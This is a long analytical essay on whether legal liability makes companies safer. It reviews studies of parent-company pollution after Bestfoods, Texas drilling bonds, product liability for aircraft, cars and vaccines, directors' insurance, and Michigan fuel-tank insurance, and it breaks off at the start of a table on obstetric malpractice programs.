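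Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, report that the average Superfund cleanup costs $43 million and some cost far more. The EPA once claimed $2.1 billion from Chemtura, the company behind the 2004 Conyers settlement, but Chemtura was bankrupt and the EPA recovered only a fraction. When a subsidiary can't pay, the EPA would like to collect from its parent.

Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it had the power to. In others, it was generally liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting facility itself or abused the corporate form. Appointing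 the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are not enough to make the parent liable.

The ruling therefore reduced parent companies' liability in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using the reports on toxic chemicals that plants must file with the EPA. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, and they mainly compared plants that shared a parent or used the same chemicals. They focused on ground pollution, which Superfund mostly deals with. Much of this is waste that plants deliberately put into landfills and wells, so the study covers pollution in general, not only accidental spills.

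Ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at the plants whose parents gained protection, relative to the others. Akey and Appel found that, in a typical year, plants reported changing equipment or production processes to reduce pollution from about 5 percent of the chemicals they handled. After the ruling, such changes became 15 to 17 percent less common where parents had gained protection, and the drop was as large as 35 percent among subsidiaries of publicly traded companies. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change. Production did not change either, and employment showed no consistent change. The plants seem to have polluted more because they invested less in prevention, not because they produced more.

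The pattern of the results also suggests that the ruling was the cause:

- Pollution did not rise at plants in the same regions that had no parent company.
- Air and water pollution, which Superfund rarely covers, did not clearly change.
- The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores, whose parents were the most likely to have faced their cleanup bills.

Investors may have expected parent companies to benefit. Around the time the Supreme Court heard the case, share prices of the parents with the most plants in the affected regions rose about 1 percent more than those of other parents. Nothing similar happened when the Court announced its decision.

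The ruling did not necessarily increase the pounds of ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent. Akey and Appel added one to the number of pounds and took the logarithm, and their percentages are relative to the average of that logarithm. They added one to include reports of zero pollution, which made up nearly 85 percent of the reports on individual chemicals. On this scale, a plant that goes from zero pounds to one counts about as much as a plant that goes from 1,000 pounds to 2,000.

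This method can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) reanalyzed data from six published papers on patents and toxic releases, and in three of them the estimate changed sign under a sounder method. *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications* (Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 46 papers that relied on this kind of measure. Between 14 and 37 percent of the estimates behind the papers' main claims gained or lost statistical significance after modest changes.

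Akey and Appel's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the logarithm, however. The share of each plant's pollution that went into the ground also rose. Investment in pollution control, which they measured only by whether a plant made a change, fell, and this is the strongest evidence in the study that liability affects care.

This finding is also compatible with Gentry and Viscusi's suggestion that employers keep their safety equipment when liability falls. Akey and Appel counted new improvements each year, so the plants could have kept all their old equipment and still reported fewer improvements. Over time, a plant that stops improving its processes will pollute more than one that continues.

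### Making drillers show that they can pay

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the owner of the chemical plant had $10 million and took no care, full insurance would cost at least $3.0 million a year but spare the owner an expected loss of only $0.3 million. The other nine-tenths of the coverage would compensate the neighbors for harm the owner could not pay for.

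A legislature can instead make insurance a condition of operating. If the insurer can tell how careful the owner is, it will charge about $1.5 million a year with basic care and $3.0 million without, so the owner saves $1.5 million by spending $0.5 million on basic care. If the plant can't earn the $2.0 million a year that insurance and basic care cost together, it closes. Requiring the owner to hold $100 million in assets would also work, as Shavell (2005) explains, because an owner who can pay for all the harm has the right incentives. But if the owner had less than that, this requirement would close even a plant that earned $3 million a year and was therefore worth running.

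Texas did something similar with oil and gas in 2001, when the legislature required every driller to provide a bond or an equivalent form of financial security. A bond is a guarantee that the state can claim if the driller fails to clean up. An outside company usually issues it and charges riskier drillers more. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied the effects of the requirement.

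Many of these drillers were judgment-proof. A fifth of them had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. A driller that disappears without plugging a well leaves an orphan well, which can leak into groundwater. Boomhower roughly estimated the damage from one orphan well at $120,000.

The requirement took effect between March 2002 and February 2003, as each driller renewed its yearly license. The table shows the share of drillers that left the industry, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

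| Size of driller | Approximate yearly revenue | Left in the year before | Left in the year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Under $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | $27,000–$86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | $86,000–$251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000–$1.05m | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | Over $1.05m | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The judgment-proof model predicts this pattern. The largest drillers already had a lot to lose, so the requirement changed little for them. Across all drillers, Boomhower estimated that the requirement raised the share leaving by 5 to 7 percentage points. There was no similar jump in Louisiana, which had no such rule.

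State regulators had assigned the renewal months, so in any given month some drillers had a bond and otherwise similar ones didn't yet. Boomhower compared them and found that output fell about 5 percent at the smallest four-fifths of drillers when they became bonded. License renewals in other years had no measurable effect. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Among the smallest three-fifths of drillers, 15.6 percent of leases changed hands in the year they became bonded, compared with the usual 9 percent.

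Environmental damage fell by much more than output. Drillers leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule took effect and about 3 a month afterward. Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging idle wells fell by about a third among the smallest four-fifths of drillers. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports no meaningful change among large drillers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell statewide by 69 percent relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

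The evidence on blowouts is the weakest of the three. Blowouts are rare, and many of the records don't reliably identify the driller, so Boomhower couldn't test whether the improvement came from small companies. He did check Texas's other changes to drilling rules in 2001 and 2002, and found mostly procedural ones, such as electronic filing.

### Did drillers become safer, or did unsafe drillers leave?

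According to the American Economic Association's summary, the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Their exit would lower the violation rate even if no other driller changed, so the one-third drop in violations among small drillers doesn't mean that a typical small driller became a third more careful.

A bond requirement can lower the violation rate without any driller changing how it works, if it drives out drillers that commit more violations than the rest. For example, if 20 of 100 small drillers commit five violations a year each and the other 80 commit one each, the total is 180, or 1.8 per driller. If the requirement drives out 10 of the worse drillers, the remaining 90 commit 130 violations, or 1.44 per driller, which is 20 percent lower. Boomhower's estimates for the two smallest groups imply that about 10 in 100 drillers left because of the rule, so departures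 on this scale are realistic. How much of the actual fall these departures explain depends on how many violations those drillers had been committing.

The drop in orphan wells looks more like a change in conduct, because the comparison includes only drillers that were leaving the industry. Those that left after the rule took effect were much more likely to deal with their wells first. But drillers needed a bond to stay in business that long, and those that couldn't get one may have been the most likely to abandon their wells.

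In the basic model, liability can reduce harm by making a careless company change its conduct or by moving its wells to a careful company. Either can prevent the same leak, so people who drink the groundwater benefit equally. But only the first shows that an organization took more care, and we can't tell from the Texas evidence how much of the improvement came from companies changing their conduct.

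### Bonds that don't cover the harm

Despite its rule, Texas still has nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones, and at least eight orphan wells burst with brine between October 2024 and May 2025 (Texas Tribune, 2025). The state has since passed another law that makes owners plug old wells, and regulators must start enforcing it in 2027.

Selling a well is one way to avoid paying to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked sales of American oil and gas wells and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. This is more direct evidence of avoidance than a count of small companies, because the study follows the dangerous wells themselves. Some buyers may be better at running old wells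 cheaply, but that wouldn't explain why they plug fewer of them.

A bond also has little effect if it is much smaller than the cost of cleanup. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, cites a government estimate that bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2019, while restoring a well site cost about $71,000. An operator that abandoned such a well would lose a bond worth 3 percent of the restoration cost it avoided. The federal government later raised the minimum bonds, but in 2026 it moved to cut the minimum bond covering all of a company's wells in a state from $500,000 to $25,000, its 1951 level. Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%* reports that the aim is to encourage more drilling.

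Utah, by contrast, now requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of abandonment, while companies with safer wells can continue to pay less, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) from EDF, an environmental campaign group. This should help careful owners who are poor, as long as regulators can tell which wells are likely to end up without an owner.

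## Does product liability make products safer, or does it keep useful products off the market?

Unlike a chemical plant's neighbors, customers can punish a company for being dangerous by shopping elsewhere. Manufacturers therefore have some incentive to sell safe products even if nobody can sue them, and liability improves safety only if it adds to that incentive. When lawsuits over light aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine multiplied, researchers found no sign that accidents fell as a result. But planes and vaccines became much more expensive, and fewer people bought them. One well-known study attributes about 24,000 fewer deaths to cuts in liability, but most of that result disappears after a reasonable change in method.

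### What counts as a defect

American product liability is strict for manufacturing defects and close to negligence for design defects and failures to warn. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, describe these three kinds of claim. A company is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked brake line in a single car, however carefully it ran the factory. For a design defect, which affects every car of a model, the injured person has to show that another design would have been safer without costing too much. For a failure to warn, they have to show that the company left out a reasonable warning.

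Courts developed these claims from 1963 onward, but people hurt by products could already sue for negligence, fraud or breach of warranty (Goldberg and Zipursky 2010, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*). The later surge in lawsuits therefore added to liability that manufacturers already faced.

### More lawsuits, but no clear fall in accidents

Polinsky and Shavell review the main statistical studies. The aviation industry's spending on liability claims for small aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin, a lawyer who had represented the manufacturer Beech Aircraft, compared the fatal accident rate before and after strict liability began around 1970. The rate fell in both periods, but more slowly after the change. He concluded that strict liability had not improved safety, and another researcher, Andrew Craig, reached a similar conclusion.

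This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and one would expect a slower fall once manufacturers have made the easy improvements. If a rate halves from 40 to 20 and then to 10, the second drop is half as large, though the proportional gain is the same. Still, the data make it unlikely that a ninefold rise in liability costs caused a large improvement.

John Graham found essentially no link between carmakers' liability and road deaths from 1950 to 1988. He measured liability by counting reported court cases about how well cars protect people in a crash, which is a rough guide to what manufacturers expected to pay. He also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a collision. Liability wasn't necessary for the improvement in any of the five, because regulators or worried customers would eventually have forced it. But liability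 seemed to speed up the change in some cases. Timing can matter a great deal, since a defect that kills 50 people a year will kill 150 more if the repair comes three years later.

The third product was the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Its manufacturers faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987. Richard Manning found that the vaccine stayed essentially the same throughout. Manufacturers may have had little chance to improve it, because biology, scientific knowledge and drug regulation limited the alternatives. The basic model predicts more care only when a company is able to take more, so this case is weak evidence about products that are easier to redesign.

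Researchers who interviewed executives got a different impression. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter in which large firms reported that liability influenced their design decisions more than regulation or reputation did. The executives also found it hard to tell what the courts wanted from them. Polinsky and Shavell set such interviews aside because interviews don't measure accidents. That is reasonable if the question is whether people were safer, but the interviews are some evidence that product designers took the threat of lawsuits into account.

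### How liability could increase deaths

Liability raises a product's price because the manufacturer has to cover its expected payments and legal costs. If the product protects people, a higher price can leave more of them unprotected.

Suppose a million people ride bicycles, and each year 10 in every 100,000 riders without a helmet die, compared with 5 in every 100,000 with one. If 600,000 wear helmets, 70 riders die each year. Now suppose liability leads to a better helmet that cuts the risk to 4.5 in 100,000, but its higher price reduces the number of wearers to 500,000. Deaths rise to 72.5 a year, even though the helmets are safer.

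Something like this may have happened with vaccines and planes. According to research that Polinsky and Shavell cite, liability raised the price of one vaccine twentyfold and reduced the number of vaccinated preschool children by more than a million. Sales of new small aircraft fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 in 1988, and manufacturers blamed liability. A 2008 study by Randy Nelson and James Drews concluded that strict liability had increased accidents because people kept flying older, more dangerous planes. Cessna, a leading manufacturer, stopped making several models in 1986. After a 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for old planes, Cessna's chief executive said the company would resume making three of them.

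Liability could also increase deaths by making users less careful, the same moral hazard that may have led coal miners to put off setting roof props. This effect is probably weaker for most consumer products. Someone using a ladder is unlikely to be thinking about compensation they might win years later, and courts can reduce the award if the user was careless. The effect is more plausible where users have much control over the danger and know their legal position, as the owner of a small plane might.

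### Did cutting liability save 24,000 lives?

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) is the study most often cited for the view that liability leads to more deaths. Rubin and Shepherd compared rates of accidental death, excluding motor vehicle deaths, across American states from 1981 to 2000, as states adopted eight kinds of limits on lawsuits. They adjusted for income, unemployment, age, race, alcohol consumption, hospital beds, lasting differences between states, and nationwide changes.

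Two of the eight reforms, caps on punitive damages and limits on making one defendant pay the other defendants' shares, had no clear effect. The table shows the other six. The last column shows the results when the analysis also allows each state its own trend in deaths.

| Reform | Change in death rate, main estimate | Deaths over all years | Change in death rate, allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|---|
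| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | 16,841 fewer | +0.1% |
| Stronger evidence required for punitive damages | −2.6% | 11,798 fewer | +0.9% |
| Limits on interest for the period before judgment | −4.9% | 9,060 fewer | −1.7% |
| Caps on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | 5,242 fewer | −2.2% |
| Subtracting the victim's insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | 14,160 more | +3.6% |
| Letting the jury hear about those payments | +2.4% | 4,468 more | −1.2% |

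The 24,000 is a net figure. Four reforms were associated with about 42,900 fewer deaths, and the last two with about 18,600 more. Normally a defendant must pay for the whole injury, even if the victim's own insurer has already paid part of it. Where a state subtracts the insurer's payments, a careless company may owe nothing. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that this weakens deterrence more than the other reforms do, so the lost deterrence outweighs any benefit from lower prices.

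That is a good explanation, and it makes the study much less one-sided than its headline number. If the estimates are right, some cuts in liability reduce deaths and others increase them.

But the estimates may be wrong, because the main method assumes that, without the reforms, deaths would have followed parallel trends in every state. Allowing each state its own trend removes the apparent benefit of product liability reform. The only effect that remains statistically significant by the usual standard is the increase in deaths when states subtract insurance payments. This version isn't certain to be better, since state trends can also absorb a real effect that builds up slowly. Still, it isn't safe to base policy on a finding of 16,841 lives saved that falls to nothing when the method changes.

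Rubin and Shepherd also tried a two-step method like the one that reversed the result for chemical spills. They predicted each state's reforms from the share of Republicans in its legislature and the number of people working in law. With this method, they estimated that limiting interest before judgment cut accidental deaths by 58 percent, and that subtracting insurance payments from damages more than doubled deaths. Effects that large are not believable, though they present them as support for their main result. Even the 4.9 percent cut in their main estimate is large for a rule about interest.

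It is also unclear how the reforms would have prevented these deaths. The largest categories were falls and poisonings, and only 6 percent of the deaths were due to medical care or drugs. Many products sell at a national price, as Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge, so a reform in one state would do little to make ladders or smoke alarms cheaper there. Better access to doctors is a more plausible explanation, because doctors can move between states. Rubin and Shepherd cite a study in which some reforms increased the supply of emergency physicians by about 11.5 percent. If that explains their result, it is mainly evidence about malpractice law and adds little to what we know about manufacturers.

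### Does liability encourage research or stop it?

A company facing lawsuits can look for a safer design or stop selling the product. The choice depends partly on how much it expects to pay in liability costs. Suppose a product earns $10 million a year before those costs, and $1 million a year of research would halve them. If liability would cost $4 million a year without the research, the research raises the company's profit from $6 million to $7 million, so the company does it. If liability would cost $25 million, the product loses $3.5 million a year even with the research, so the company stops selling the product and doesn't do the research.

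The economist Kip Viscusi and his coauthor Michael Moore found this pattern across American industries. Higher liability costs went with more product research where those costs were low relative to sales, but with less where they were very high. The number of new products followed a similar pattern (results summarized in Viscusi 2012, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*).

Viscusi admits it is hard to tell cause from effect. Companies that do more research launch more new products, and new products may attract more lawsuits. He and Moore also found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike new technology, but it could equally mean that new products have more undiscovered dangers.

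Society doesn't always lose when research is lost. In the example, if the $25 million accurately measures the injuries, the product does more harm than good and withdrawing it is the right result. But if juries have set damages at five times the real harm, liability has driven a useful product off the market. Viscusi thinks large and unpredictable awards often do this, and the concern is greatest for products like vaccines, which also protect people who don't buy them.

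Viscusi goes too far when he concludes from Rubin and Shepherd's study that reducing liability costs makes people safer. His own research with Moore suggests that moderate liability can encourage companies to develop new products, some of which will be safer.

### The uneasy case and the easy one

Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability often isn't worth what it costs, especially for widely sold products. They point out that a company can lose sales when its product hurts people. Sales of Odwalla juice fell by 90 percent in 1996 after contaminated juice killed one person and made sixty ill. Audi's American sales dropped by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. Regulators also watch popular products closely, and journalists are keen to report their dangers. If these pressures already persuade a manufacturer to fit a safety device, liability doesn't make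 the product any safer.

Liability is also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that for every dollar an injured person receives, the system spends another dollar on lawyers and administration. This doesn't weaken deterrence, since the company has to pay either way, but a system that spends $100 million to move $100 million to victims has to bring $100 million of benefits, in prevented accidents or otherwise, to break even. Polinsky and Shavell think compensation adds little to those benefits because most Americans already have some insurance.

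Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the studies of planes, cars and vaccines can't support this conclusion, because those studies test the move from negligence to defect-based liability, not what would happen if buyers couldn't sue at all. They also consider planes and vaccines unusual products. A plane is useless if it can't stay in the air, so its manufacturer would try hard to prevent crashes under any law.

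They are right that nobody has tested the removal of all liability, but the studies are more informative than they acknowledge. A rise from two lawsuits a year to 217 greatly increases what a company can expect to pay, whatever the legal theory behind the suits. If liability strongly affected safety in these industries, that increase should have had some visible effect. The studies support the narrower conclusion that more liability brought little extra safety in three heavily regulated industries.

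Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that liability, markets and regulation depend on one another. Lawsuits can uncover dangers that buyers and regulators then act on, so without lawsuits, markets and regulation might put less pressure on companies. Both sides cite the tire maker Firestone, whose worldwide sales fell by half after it recalled defective tires. This shows how severely buyers can punish a company. But buyers can't respond to a danger until someone discovers it, and by the time of the recall the tires had probably killed several hundred people over several years.

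In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) deny that they want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They add that their critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents, and that they ignore its costs. Both points are fair, but there are so few studies that the lack of one showing a benefit is only weak evidence that there is none. Much of the dispute is about who has to prove their case. Polinsky and Shavell want evidence that liability is worth its cost, while Goldberg and Zipursky want evidence before a legislature takes away an injured person's right to sue. Goldberg and Zipursky value that right partly because it lets people hold a company to account, which is a reason to keep it even if it prevents few accidents.

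The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that the evidence for liability without fault is only modest. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is more useful for products that few people buy, such as a space heater from a small local manufacturer, because the press and regulators may never notice a problem with them.

### Which products need liability most

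The case against liability is strongest for products whose dangers are easy to see and already regulated, and whose buyers know what they are getting. Small aircraft are a good example, because pilots have strong reasons to check a plane's safety record and federal investigators examine every crash. The case is also strong for vaccines, because a higher price leaves children unprotected and the manufacturer may have no safer design to offer. Congress responded to the vaccine lawsuits by setting up a separate compensation program.

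Liability can do more to improve safety when buyers can't see the danger. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, gives the example of a defect that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Almost no user will have an accident either way, so users learn very little about the defect from their own experience. Yet if a million people use the product, the defect injures 100 more of them. Liability can also do more for chemicals that cause cancer decades later, because the company may have made its money long before buyers learn of the harm. Even well-informed buyers may give safety too little weight if an insurer covers their injuries and charges them the same premium whatever they buy.

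A product's popularity is therefore an imperfect guide to whether buyers will learn of its dangers. A widely sold product can have a hidden defect, while the regulars at a small restaurant will soon hear about food poisoning. Audi's experience suggests that buyers can also punish a company that wasn't at fault, since a later government study attributed the sudden acceleration to driver error.

Liability matters most when a product hurts people who didn't buy it. A pizza restaurant will lose customers if its food makes them sick, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the argument for liability is stronger here. They give the example of the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the next quarter.

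## Does liability still change behavior when insurers pay and managers decide?

A damages award has to pass through an insurer and several budgets before it affects the person who chose the precaution, and most of the incentive to take care can disappear on the way. Insurers can restore some of it by charging careless customers more. When Michigan gas stations had to buy insurance priced that way, they had fewer fuel leaks. But insurers do little to monitor company directors, and they rarely act on a doctor's record of claims. Hospitals have learned from past lawsuits how patients get hurt, but fear of being sued may discourage staff from reporting errors.

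### How an award reaches the person who chose the precaution

Suppose a company owns ten factories, and the manager of one of them can spend $50,000 a year on maintenance that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 15 percent to 5 percent. If the company is liable and has no insurance, the maintenance saves it an average of $100,000 a year in liability. The table shows how much of that saving remains under other arrangements. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays.

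| Who saves, and under what arrangement | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|
| The company, with no insurance | $100,000 |
| The company, with full insurance at a flat premium | $0 |
| The company, with a flat premium and a $100,000 deductible | $10,000 |
| The company, with that deductible and experience rating that later recovers $600,000 per accident | $70,000 |
| The factory, if head office splits that cost equally among all ten | $7,000 |
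| The factory's manager, if half of all managers leave before the bill arrives | $3,500 |

Full insurance at a flat premium removes the incentive entirely. Experience rating restores enough of it to make the maintenance worthwhile for the company as a whole, because the $70,000 benefit exceeds the $50,000 cost. But the manager has to find the whole $50,000 in this year's budget and can expect only $3,500 of the benefit. Delay weakens the incentive further, since a dollar due in five years is worth only 68 cents today at 8 percent interest.

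Head office can fix much of this. It can charge each factory for its own claims, which raises the factory's saving from $7,000 to $70,000. It can also deduct the expected cost of an accident from the factory's budget as soon as the accident happens, before the manager moves on. Or it can order the maintenance, if it knows enough about the factory to judge that it is worth doing.

Tying managers' pay to safety is difficult. A bonus for few recorded injuries also rewards managers who persuade workers not to report injuries. A bonus for completing inspections is harder to cheat, but managers may neglect hazards that aren't on the inspection list.

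### Insurance for company directors

Shareholders can sue directors and officers personally over decisions that damage the company. *Changing Guards* (Verstein, 2022) reports that almost all public companies buy insurance for their executives. These lawsuits are a simpler case than the factory, because the people who can be sued are the ones who make the decisions.

It is also where van Rooij and Brownlee found the clearest evidence of deterrence. They relied on a 2015 review by Martin Boyer and Sharon Tennyson, which covered seven studies linking this insurance to riskier or worse decisions. One looked at 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996. The more insurance a company's executives had, the worse its shares did over the next three years, which suggests that some executives had knowingly sold overpriced shares. Another found that companies whose directors had insurance were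 more likely to overpay when buying other companies. Several found that companies with this insurance were more likely to have to correct their published earnings.

These results don't prove that insurance made executives reckless. An executive who knows the shares are overpriced can expect lawsuits when the price falls, and so has a reason to buy more insurance beforehand. The insurance would then predict the bad result without causing it. That would still mean executives think ahead about lawsuits, which they must do for liability to deter them.

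These studies concern financial harm to shareholders, who chose to invest, rather than injuries to workers, customers or neighbors. Shareholders with stakes in many companies may also want some of the extra risk, because they can absorb a few failures, whereas a chemical plant's neighbors gain nothing when its owner takes more risk.

Insurers could make up for the weaker incentive by monitoring the companies they insure. Boyer and Tennyson reviewed another six studies and found no sign that they do. Premiums seemed to be higher where lawsuits were more likely, but it wasn't clear that higher premiums made executives more careful. That isn't surprising, because the company, not its executives, pays the premiums.

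The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed brokers, underwriters and others in the business. According to Insurance Journal (2007), they found that liability insurers neither required customers to take measures to prevent losses nor helped them do so, whereas property insurers often make such measures a condition of coverage. The liability insurers also let customers choose their own lawyers. They did consider how well a company was run, especially what they called its "culture" and "character," when deciding whether to insure it and at what price (Baker and Griffith, 2007, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*).

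According to Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, managers' motives partly explain why insurers don't monitor companies. Managers buy the insurance to protect themselves, so they have little reason to choose an insurer that would inspect their work. Verstein adds that insurers can ignore bad management because they expect to recover their losses through later premiums, and he proposes making companies change insurers regularly. If he is right, the shareholders who lost money eventually pay for the lawsuit through the company's premiums, while the executives pay nothing.

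### Do insurers act as private regulators?

Directors' insurance may be an unusually bad case. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. An insurer has detailed records of what goes wrong, and it makes more money when fewer things go wrong. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that government regulators aren't paid for performance. One of their examples is an insurer-funded laboratory that tests building methods against simulated hurricanes.

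In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways liability insurers can influence their customers. They can base prices on risk, turn customers away, write conditions into the policy, control how claims are handled, give safety advice, pay for research and work with government regulators.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think that insurers seldom reduce harm below what it would be without insurance. They think most of these methods only limit the moral hazard that insurance creates. Suppose a group of companies would have 10 accidents a year if they paid for all the harm themselves, and 15 if they had full insurance at a flat price. An insurer that uses deductibles and inspections to bring the number down to 12 has helped, but there are still more accidents than there would be without insurance. The insurer would be doing a regulator's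 job only if it got the number below 10.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) collects examples of insurers both encouraging and undermining safety. Some have audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm where companies would otherwise have poor incentives, for example because they are judgment-proof. If such companies would have 20 accidents uninsured and 10 with good incentives, an insurer that got the number down to 12 would be an improvement.

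### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The best test of these claims comes from gas stations. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of coverage. Many stations are small businesses that couldn't afford to clean up a bad leak, so the rule addresses the same problem as the Texas drilling requirement.

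Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when the source of that coverage changed. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana had set up public funds that paid for leaks. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, regardless of its age, and a gasoline tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

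Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. At one large insurer, the yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent. Some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks.

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|
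| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

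The estimate assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's did. Michigan started with a higher rate, so its rate might instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's. In that case the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

The incentive was large enough to explain a change in behavior. A station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks one year sooner saved about $3,300 in premiums, while paying for the replacement a year early cost it about $2,700. Under a public fund, it would have saved nothing. Yin and colleagues had no direct records of stations' spending on prevention. But among stations that stayed open throughout, the number of tanks more than 20 years old rose by 31 percent in Illinois and didn't rise in Michigan.

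About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from those surviving stations, and the rest came from stations that closed. Michigan didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did, but the ones it lost had been leakier. As with the Texas drillers, the total combines companies that became more careful with careless ones that left, but here the data are good enough to separate the two.

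Owners in Michigan also had a new reason to hide leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did. The federal penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day, inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank, and anyone buying a station would normally test the soil. A more serious weakness is that only one state made the switch. Michigan also had more old tanks than its neighbors, so the 1998 federal deadline for upgrading them might have reduced leaks more there even without the switch. Yin and colleagues called for similar studies of the nine other states that later closed their funds.

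The study supports Ben-Shahar and Logue with good evidence that insurers' prices can change what companies buy. It doesn't refute Abraham and Schwarcz, because it compares private insurance with flat-priced public coverage, which is like going from 15 accidents to 12 in the example above. Nobody observed the same stations without coverage. We can only infer that insurance may well have been better than no coverage, since many of the stations would have been judgment-proof.

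Tanks are also easy to insure well. An insurer can find out a tank's age and material, and leaks are common enough to show which kinds fail. The risk from a director's judgment, or from a danger that has never caused a loss, is much harder to price.

### Why insurers rarely act on a doctor's record

Doctors are an in-between case, because their insurers have long records of claims but often make little use of them. Studdert and Mello (2019), in *In From the Cold?*, report that 1 percent of American physicians accounted for about a third of all paid malpractice claims between 2005 and 2014. Yet insurers don't systematically estimate which doctors are likely to be sued again, and if they respond to a bad record at all, they drop the doctor. Studdert and Mello use the term "science fiction" for a story in which an insurer notices three similar lawsuits against one cardiologist, finds that his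 knowledge of heart drugs is out of date, and makes him take a course before it will renew his policy at the standard rate.

The 1 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone could concentrate claims among a few doctors. Studdert and Mello give the example of 100 doctors who face one claim between them, so that 1 percent of the doctors account for all the claims. They note that such figures mean more over a long period and a large population, and they think past claims can help identify higher-risk doctors. An insurer that dropped such a doctor would protect its own finances, but patients would be no safer if another insurer took the doctor on.

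### What hospitals learned from lawsuits

A lawsuit also produces information. Lawyers and medical experts spend months working out how a patient was hurt, and the insurer keeps the file. Anesthesiologists were the first to use these files systematically. Starting in 1984, according to Studdert and Mello, a team at the University of Washington persuaded several dozen insurers to share their closed claims, looked for the causes of injuries and developed ways to prevent them. The profession also adopted standards for monitoring patients throughout an operation.

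Others have copied the idea. The insurer for Harvard's hospitals set up a business that analyzes claims from dozens of insurers and health care providers, which now include about 30 percent of all closed malpractice claims in the United States. Participants learn what went wrong and how they compare with others.

*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* (Cardoso, Zarin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed attempts to reduce both injuries and lawsuits, mostly in childbirth. The results look impressive, but most come from comparing the same hospitals before and after a change.

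| Program | Reported change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
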